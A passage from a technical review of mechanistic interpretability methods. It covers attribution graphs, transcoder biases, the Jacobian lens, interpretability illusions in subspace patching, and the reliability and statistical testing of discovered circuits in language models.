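A feature that is active for both 1+4 and 2+3 must therefore also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, so it can't detect that a sum is exactly 5. Lookup features for particular pairs of digits allow a feature in a later layer to detect this.

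Inhibiting the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. But inhibiting the features for the final 9 gave 91, whereas the same pattern would give 92. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active in other kinds of text. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of a journal volume, which depends on the volume number and the year the journal began. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model reuses a calculation step outside arithmetic problems.

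Lindsey and colleagues also found signs of planning in rhymed couplets. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the next line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the wording of the line as well as its last word. When the researchers injected a planned word in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated.

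### What the graphs hide

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The Dallas graph therefore shows that a two-step mechanism can exist in a production model, but not how often such models use one.

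Error terms are one reason for the failures. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so the trace stops when it reaches one. When the researchers scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, and they couldn't trace why the model refused.

The frozen attention weights are a more serious problem for reasoning. A graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why a head attended to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". The graph attributes the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is the main thing an induction head computes. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer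 "B" to the letter B but does not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

The attention heads that find a matching rule in the logic problems of Hong, Dikkala and colleagues also depend on where they attend, so an attribution graph would probably miss much of what makes that circuit work. Attribution graphs are better suited to questions like the Dallas one, because recall relies more on MLPs.

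The interventions also have limits. Ameisen and colleagues kept attention frozen during their perturbations, so they could not detect effects that pass through changes in attention. They usually changed whole groups of features and reported the layer range with the largest effect. In a broader check, the graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablation. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change but much worse many layers later. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the effect on the model's output as the most important test, partly because their method of intervening guarantees some of the predicted effects on nearby features.

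### Checks by other researchers

Several groups have re-implemented the method for open models, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests it on a task whose circuit researchers had already described. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should complete the year with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had earlier found MLP neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones, with the boundary depending on the starting year.

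Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features and built a graph for this one prompt. It then varied the starting year and computed how much each influential feature would raise or lower the score of every possible ending.

| Feature | Starting years | Endings it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Little dependence on the year | Above about 12, most strongly above 60 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
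| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
| 402486 | Under 27 | Low numbers, including wrong answers |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even numbers |

The features were relevant to the task, and some resembled the known neurons. But several looked more like entries in a lookup table than a general comparison. Feature 425104 promotes 62 even when the war began in 1790, so other features would have to correct for it. The feature that promotes even numbers also responds just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons". Goodfire suggests that it represents opposition in general.

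Goodfire describes the overall picture as less clean than the earlier one. Choosing features from a single prompt may explain part of the difference, since a feature for wars that began around 1711 may not matter for 1790. The comparison also measures only each feature's direct contribution to the output and ignores how features interact. The comparison supports using attribution graphs to find relevant parts, but does not show that they recover a known circuit accurately.

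*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) raises a problem with the transcoders themselves. The paper uses a toy network with two MLP layers that computes

$$(a \oplus b) \wedge (c \oplus d),$$

where $\oplus$ means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. The first layer compares the inputs within each pair, and the second checks whether both comparisons came out true. The trained transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer feature. Its first-layer features recognised whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly. A graph built from it would show one step where the network takes two.

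The usual sparsity penalty encourages this. For each active feature, it depends on the combined length of all the vectors that the feature writes. If a feature writes a vector of length $r$ to each of $N$ layers, the combined length is

$$\sqrt{r^2 + \cdots + r^2} = r\sqrt{N},$$

whereas $N$ separate features that each write to one layer would have a total length of $Nr$. With four layers, that is $2r$ against $4r$. An early feature that jumps ahead is therefore cheaper than a chain of intermediate ones.

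The toy network has only 16 possible inputs, which makes a lookup table easy to learn. In real models the evidence is preliminary, because nobody knows the true circuit. Cross-layer transcoders and transcoders trained for single layers sometimes produced very different explanations of the same behaviour. For a word in a widely copied software licence, the cross-layer graph suggested pure memorisation, while the single-layer graph included general features for lists of verbs. Steering those features also changed the model's predictions on an invented licence, so the cross-layer graph probably left out a mechanism that the model uses.

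This bias would tend to remove Texas from the Dallas graph, so it can't explain why Texas appears there. But it could exaggerate the shortcut, because an early Dallas feature might write "Austin" into later layers when the model actually computes it through Texas. Inhibiting the Dallas features doesn't show whether this happens, because it also weakens the Texas features. A better test would inhibit the Dallas features while holding the Texas features at their usual values. Until that test is done, the two-step route has better support than the shortcut.

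### Reading concepts a model could put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read intermediate values without building a graph. Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would affect the final layer, at the same token and later ones, averaged over many positions and 1,000 texts:

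$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then by the output matrix $W_U$ gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A high score means that the activation tends to make the model produce that token, now or later. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues used a simpler readout for bridge entities, which applies $W_U$ directly to the activation and works less well in early layers.

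Each word also has a direction at each layer, so the researchers can swap two words without changing the rest of the activation. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps made the expected new answer rank first in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

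The "ant" direction might have contained information about the number 6, the same difficulty as with California and Sacramento. To check, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. The intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier, which supports the view that the model uses the concept before it has the answer. In another example, Opus 4.5 computed (4+17)×2+7. The lens's top-ranked number was 21 at first, 42 in later layers, and finally 49, and patching experiments confirmed this order.

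Another experiment tests how much of the information a probe detects affects the model's answer. For each intermediate concept, the researchers computed a probe direction from the average activations on prompts that imply the concept. They split this direction into a part built from up to 25 lens directions, which they call the J-space component, and a remainder. The J-space component typically explained 10 to 15% of the probe's variance. The table gives the results of swaps on 90 two-hop prompts.

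| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new answer came first |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two concepts | 60% |
| The J-space component of the probe | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The probe's direction therefore affected the answer mainly through the small part that the lens picks out. This result is more useful than finding that a whole probe direction matters, because it shows which part does. The lens has a built-in advantage, though, because it defines its directions by their average effect on the model's words.

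Whether the model uses a readable concept also depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish and replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" at the tokens of the accompanying question. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into it. The word "Spanish" was readable at similar rates in all these tasks. The swap didn't change the passage's tokens, so the model may have taken the language from them when it continued the text.

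A second task avoids that problem because the researchers intervened at every position. When the model had to break lines at a consistent width, the lens showed no character counts, and changing the count directions had no effect on where the lines broke. When the researchers asked the model for the count, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping them changed the answer. The model must still represent line width in some form to break lines correctly.

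The researchers compare these representations to the global workspace proposed in neuroscience, which makes a small amount of information available to many mental processes at once. The same swap of "France" for "China" supports the comparison, since it changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps produced the expected answer only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were already weak in the lens. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. These results are strong evidence that models use some readable intermediate values in several ways, but they don't identify which heads and MLPs read those values.

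In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) applied the lens to two open models that navigate small grids. They summed the lens probabilities of direction-related words at each token, then trained probes to predict the model's next move. For GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe reached 80% accuracy at the tokens with the highest totals and 61% at random tokens. The lens alone reached 27%, close to the 25% expected by chance. The lens could locate information about the move without identifying the move itself, and the paper makes no claim about whether the model used that information.

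### Predicting what an edit will do

A correct account of why a model behaves as it does should help someone predict what would change that behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this standard to test tools for reading activations. Their automated pipeline, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each prompt and looks for unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, a function's misleading parameter names caused a model to make a coding error.

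A separate AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiments, then saw the original transcript and one proposed edit and estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also make five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations: an SAE, a model that answers questions about the activations, or a model that describes them in words. None of the tools improved the estimates compared with reading the transcript alone. This result held for two target models and three families of predictor.

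The tools sometimes helped. In the coding example, one output stated that the model was probably generating a random number between a minimum and a maximum, which pointed to the misleading names. Other outputs missed the relevant information or misled the agent. They usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other, so the agent had to guess the connection.

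Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the behaviours were simple and that the likely causes were often visible in the transcript. Tools might add more when a model's reasons don't show in its text. CHIVE did not test attribution graphs, whose edges are explicit predictions about what affects what. The same evaluation could test them by measuring whether an agent with a graph predicts the effect of an edit better than an agent with only the transcript.

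## What interventions leave undecided about a circuit

Researchers usually answer doubts about a probe by intervening on the model. But an intervention puts the model into a state it would not have reached by itself. The result also depends on what the researchers change, how they search for it and how they score the effect.

### Effects through an unused route

A patch along a single direction can change the output as a hypothesis predicts, even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion.

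Suppose that one layer's activation consists of two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$. The first is 1 on prompts about Texas and −1 on prompts about California, but nothing later in the model reads it. The second is 0 on all these prompts, although later layers would favour Austin if it were positive and Sacramento if it were negative. The model gets its answer by some other route. Now patch from the Texas prompt into the California prompt along $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$:

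$$(-1,0) + \big[v\cdot(1,0) - v\cdot(-1,0)\big]\,v = (-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1).$$

The second number has risen from 0 to 1, so the model shifts towards Austin. The patch works only because $v$ combines $h_1$, which varies with the state, and $h_2$, which can influence the output. The result can still make it look as if $v$ carries the state. Patching $h_1$ alone has no effect because nothing uses it, and patching $h_2$ alone has no effect because it is 0 in both runs. Patching both gives $(1,0)$, which also leaves the answer unchanged.

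MLPs have room for many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each MLP maps 3,072 hidden numbers to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) on the name task to find a direction that encodes which name comes first. They searched first in the layer 8 MLP, which sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little to the circuit, and then in the residual stream after that layer. The table gives the average percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

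| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |

(For the residual stream, the last row counts only what the three name movers' queries read.)

Patching the MLP direction removed almost half of the preference, although replacing the MLP's entire activation slightly strengthened it. This is the same pattern as in the two-number example. The direction also worked on test sentences with new names, places and templates, so overfitting doesn't explain its effect. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. The residual-stream direction looks much more trustworthy. Patching the whole residual-stream activation has a similar effect to patching the direction,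 and the direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

Comparing the effect of changing a direction with the effect of changing the whole activation is therefore an easy check for this problem. Shalev Merin's country directions pass this check, since clamping them at the city's name had almost as much effect as swapping the whole activation.

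### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They point out that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction, and they would count the MLP result as a failure to find anything. The model's preference for the right name can halve without changing its answer, for instance if that name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that consistently shifts the preference by half matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

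The small effect on answers is a good reason to report accuracy as well as score differences, but it doesn't remove the problem. On factual questions, Makelov and colleagues found MLP directions in GPT-2 XL that did change the answer, for example from Paris to Rome for the location of the Eiffel Tower. The effect disappeared when they kept only the part of each direction that the model reads. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce one particular answer, so it need not represent locations in general.

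Their other main argument is that the test for illusions also rejects good directions. They use a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers $(x,0,x)$ and outputs $2h_2+h_3$, which equals $x$. The third number, $h_3$, carries the signal. If the input is 1, patching $h_3$ from a run with input 5 gives $(1,0,5)$ and an output of 5. Patching along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $(3,2,1)$ and again an output of 5.

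Wu and colleagues split the direction of $h_3$ into a part that the output ignores, $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, and a part that it reads, $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Patching along the second part raises the output only to 1.8, so the test seems to reject the direction that really carries the signal. However, this result depends on the vector's length. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length one, and after rescaling the result is

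$$(1,0,1) + \frac{4}{\sqrt5}\cdot\frac{(0,2,1)}{\sqrt5} = (1,\,1.6,\,1.8), \qquad 2(1.6)+1.8 = 5.$$

Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this toy network rescaling removes it. However, the misleading direction also passes the test. The network has only one output number, so every direction that affects the output has the same readable part. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

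The more basic disagreement is about what counts as part of a mechanism. One can view the layer 8 MLP as containing two representations of name order that normally cancel out, and Wu and colleagues regard such findings as facts about how networks represent information. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that this explains every case, because by their argument, such a direction should exist in almost any MLP between two components that communicate. They accept that the labels for the two directions are arbitrary in the toy network, since rotating the hidden layer swaps their roles. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream.

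### Activations outside the normal range

Every input to the toy network produces a hidden activation of the form $(x,0,x)$. The patched activation $(3,2,1)$ does not have this form, so the rest of the network receives an activation that no input produces. Makelov and colleagues observed a similar effect in GPT-2. The MLP's output normally distinguishes only weakly between the two name orders, but after the patch it distinguished them strongly and in the opposite direction.

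Wu and colleagues' claim that interchange interventions stay within the range of activations that inputs produce holds for swapping a whole activation, but not for swapping part of one. Even the patch on $h_3$ gives $(1,0,5)$, which no input produces. An unusual activation therefore doesn't prove that a patch is misleading, but it does mean the patch partly measures how the model handles unfamiliar states. Swapping whole activations reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because later layers still receive a mixture of two runs.

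A model may also respond to the intervention itself. In the Brown University study *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) examined how OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B adds three-digit numbers. For 204 + 443, its chain of thought adds 400 to 204, then 40, then 3. The researchers prepared 256 such chains in a fixed format, changed a digit in one step, and checked whether the next result changed to match. It did in only 39.3% of cases on average. Even when the model just had to copy the final sum from the previous line, it gave the original answer about half the time.

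These results suggest that the model often ignores its written steps. But when Kang and colleagues let it continue freely after a change, it explicitly corrected the error in 73.3% of 60 hand-labelled chains. The model may therefore rely on its steps when they are correct and switch to another source when it detects a mistake. In that case, the intervention underestimates how much the model uses its chain of thought in ordinary runs.

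To test this, Kang and colleagues patched the activations at one layer at a time instead of changing the text. For one of the intermediate sums, patches in layers 5 to 19 mostly made the model follow the new value, while earlier and later patches mostly left the original result unchanged. They propose that the early layers check the chain for inconsistencies, so a change made after that check goes undetected. They also report that holding the attention patterns fixed can make the model use a different pathway.

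Another possible explanation for the layer result is that an activation from a middle layer may encode more than the changed digit, including sums that the model has started to compute, so patching it could transfer more of the answer. Under either explanation, whether the model appears to use a step depends on where the researchers intervene. When the name movers in GPT-2 are missing, backup heads take over the same job, but here the replacement route also changes whether the written chain describes the computation.

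### Alignments that fit any network

DAS searches only for rotations of the activations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the search can use any invertible map $\phi$. The swap then has the form

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}[\phi(h),\,\phi(h_{\text{source}})]\big),$$

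where the swap replaces only the coordinates assigned to one variable. They proved that under five assumptions, some such map gives a perfect match between any network and any algorithm for the task:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, there is some activation that would produce each possible output.
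- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. For the Dallas question, $\phi$ could identify the prompt from the activation, compute Texas itself and store it in a separate coordinate. If a researcher then replaces Texas with California, $\phi^{-1}$ can return an activation that makes the network output Sacramento. The match would be perfect even if the network had linked Dallas directly to Austin. Pimentel, who worked on this proof, had earlier made a similar argument about probes.

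The problem also appears in practice. Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as maps and tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the name task. In models with random weights, they found perfect alignments at every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map gave a near-perfect alignment at every stage of training. In a smaller network that compares pairs of objects, the relevant variables seemed harder to find in the third layer when the maps were linear, but this difference between layers disappeared with non-linear maps.

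Restricting the search to linear maps avoids the theorem, and their scores followed the Pythia model's accuracy much more closely. But this restriction assumes that networks encode variables linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they had learned some of the task themselves.

Testing on new material is another safeguard. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data. The non-linear maps scored poorly when the training and test sentences used different names. A search should therefore be required to succeed on new names or facts and to fail on an untrained network. These tests would still miss some mistakes, because the misleading MLP direction that Makelov and colleagues found also worked on new names.

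### Different circuits for the same task

The working circuit that a search finds may also be only one of many. Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on Boolean functions and listed every candidate explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Méloux and colleagues found several error-free circuits per network, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network.

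*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux et al., 2025) also examines edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), a popular method of searching for circuits. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component, which is much faster than patching them one by one. Makou and colleagues report that this analysis found scores that varied widely from one input to another. Averaging over many prompts can therefore produce a circuit that looks stable but doesn't accurately describe what the model does on most of them.

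Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this variation on six tasks, including addition, the name task and science questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and two search methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of components. The task's circuit was the set of components selected for at least half of the examples. They repeated this with individual MLP neurons. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for EAP-IG and the second for relevance patching.

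| Measure | Heads and whole MLPs | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 / 5.4 points | 29.4 / 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent across examples, but removing a different task's circuit hurt performance almost as much as removing the task's own circuit. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, but they included very little of what the model used on each example. SAE features gave similar results to neurons in the one model tested.

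The larger components have low specificity partly because they contain so much. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLPs. Setting that many MLPs to zero would probably harm almost any task. If both removals reduce accuracy to near zero, the two accuracies can differ only slightly, however specialised the circuits are. Some components were task-specific. Removing those that belonged only to the addition circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. Nguyen and colleagues' deduction heads had intermediate specificity, since removing them harmed performance on logic more than on general knowledge.

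The choice of search method also made a large difference. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

### A shared mechanism behind different circuits

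Makou and colleagues argue that circuits can look different and still do the same thing. They studied the task that induction heads solve, in which a model has to continue "A B C D … A B C" with D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control set with a natural mixture. They ran three searches for each condition in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, producing 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, replaces the signal along each connection with its value on a corrupted prompt and drops the connection if the output hardly changes.

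The circuits varied with word frequency. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band had an average overlap of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The gap was small but statistically reliable. A researcher who looked only at the circuits might have concluded that the model copies rare and common words differently.

The functional tests gave little support to that conclusion. Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found only for one band. The added connections improved accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97% as much as on their own band. Between 87 and 93% of them appeared in only one of the three searches for their band, so they were mostly artifacts of individual searches. In models with more than 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered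 at least 99% of the accuracy that the set common to all five lacked. When the researchers swapped activations between bands, the model's output followed the swapped-in activation at least 94% of the time.

The shared connections fit the known copying mechanism. They included a disproportionate number of previous-token heads and, in the three largest models, of induction heads. The researchers also trained small transformers on a task that requires two mechanisms, and their tests detected the difference. Insensitive tests are therefore unlikely to explain the negative result for word frequency.

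In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits found with common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. The connections shared by all conditions also recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in that model. The stable mechanism is therefore better described as a set of roles that interchangeable connections can fill than as a fixed list of connections that every search finds.

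Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show that even how much circuits overlap can depend on a detail of the analysis. They trained transformers to choose the next step in short proofs written for the proof checker Lean. In one problem, the model must prove "p and q, or r" from proofs of p and q. They compared the circuits of an ordinary model with those of a sparse model whose training had set 75% of the weights to zero.

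The two models' ten highest-scoring attention heads had an overlap of 0.666. But many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by head number, which favoured the same heads in both models. When the researchers broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. Groups of connections had an overlap of 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected by chance.

For proofs that combine several rules, Sheng and Fu identified components that did not appear in the circuits for the individual rules. Removing these components from the sparse model reduced accuracy on the combined proofs from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the individual rules stayed at 99.5% or higher. This is good evidence that some components specifically help to combine rules, although the list of components in the circuit was not enough to identify a unique mechanism.

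All three 2026 studies found that a single search does not identify the circuit for a task. Their results on stability also conflict less than they appear to. Li and Subramani found that large components recur while individual neurons vary, and Makou and colleagues found that many components recur while the connections between them vary. Li and Subramani did not test whether one example's neurons could replace another's, so their varying neuron circuits might also be interchangeable. But Makou and colleagues defend a common mechanism only for copying and, in a smaller replication, grammatical agreement. They did not show that the shared core is unnecessary for unrelated tasks, which is the problem Li and Subramani raise.

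### What a statistical test can establish

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned requirements similar to those that Wang and colleagues had set for their name circuit into statistical tests. Let $\Delta$ be the circuit's score on a prompt minus the full model's score. The equivalence test starts from the hypothesis that each is about equally likely to do better,

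$$\left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac12\right| < \epsilon,$$

with $\epsilon = 0.1$ in their experiments, and rejects the circuit if the data contradict this. Two other strict tests check different requirements:

- Independence: after removing the circuit, the remaining model's score should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score. A relationship means that the removed circuit did not contain everything relevant.
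- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of irrelevant connections, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and then remove parts of them.

Of the six circuits tested, the two that programmers had built into a model by hand behaved as expected, but none of the four that researchers had discovered in trained transformers passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed two, and a circuit for completing programming documentation passed the minimality test. Removing 20% of the connections from two of the circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

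How strongly a pass on these tests supports a circuit depends on the sample size, although Shi and colleagues regard a pass as strong evidence. A circuit passes unless the data show a problem with it, so even a poor circuit can pass when there are few prompts. The equivalence test also counts only how often the circuit does better than the full model, not by how much. Suppose the full model always prefers the right name by 3 points, while the circuit prefers it by 6 points on half of the prompts and by 0 on the rest. The circuit passes despite behaving quite differently from the model.

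Two more flexible tests compare a circuit with random ones. The sufficiency test asks whether it reproduces the model better than, say, 90% of random circuits of the same size, and the partial necessity test asks whether removing it does more damage. A circuit that was better than only 90% of random circuits would beat 100 of them in a row with probability

$$0.9^{100} \approx 0.00003.$$

Each of Makou and colleagues' 75 circuits outperformed all 100 random circuits it was compared with. But the 75 circuits differed from one another, often in most of their connections. Passing such a test is therefore strong evidence that a circuit contains relevant parts, but not that it is the only circuit that would pass.

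The faithfulness score also depends on what researchers disable. Many studies select connections but keep every outgoing connection of each selected component. Makou and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of their common set by 22 to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. The largest increase was in the largest model, where the selected connections alone were only 12% accurate. A high score can therefore come mostly from connections outside the proposed circuit.

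The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, compares search methods on common tasks. Makou and colleagues report that a version of EAP-IG has the best average result on MIB among circuit-finding methods. On their own copying task, however, in models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99%. A good result on MIB is a reason to try a method on a new task, but the circuit it finds still has to be tested on that task.
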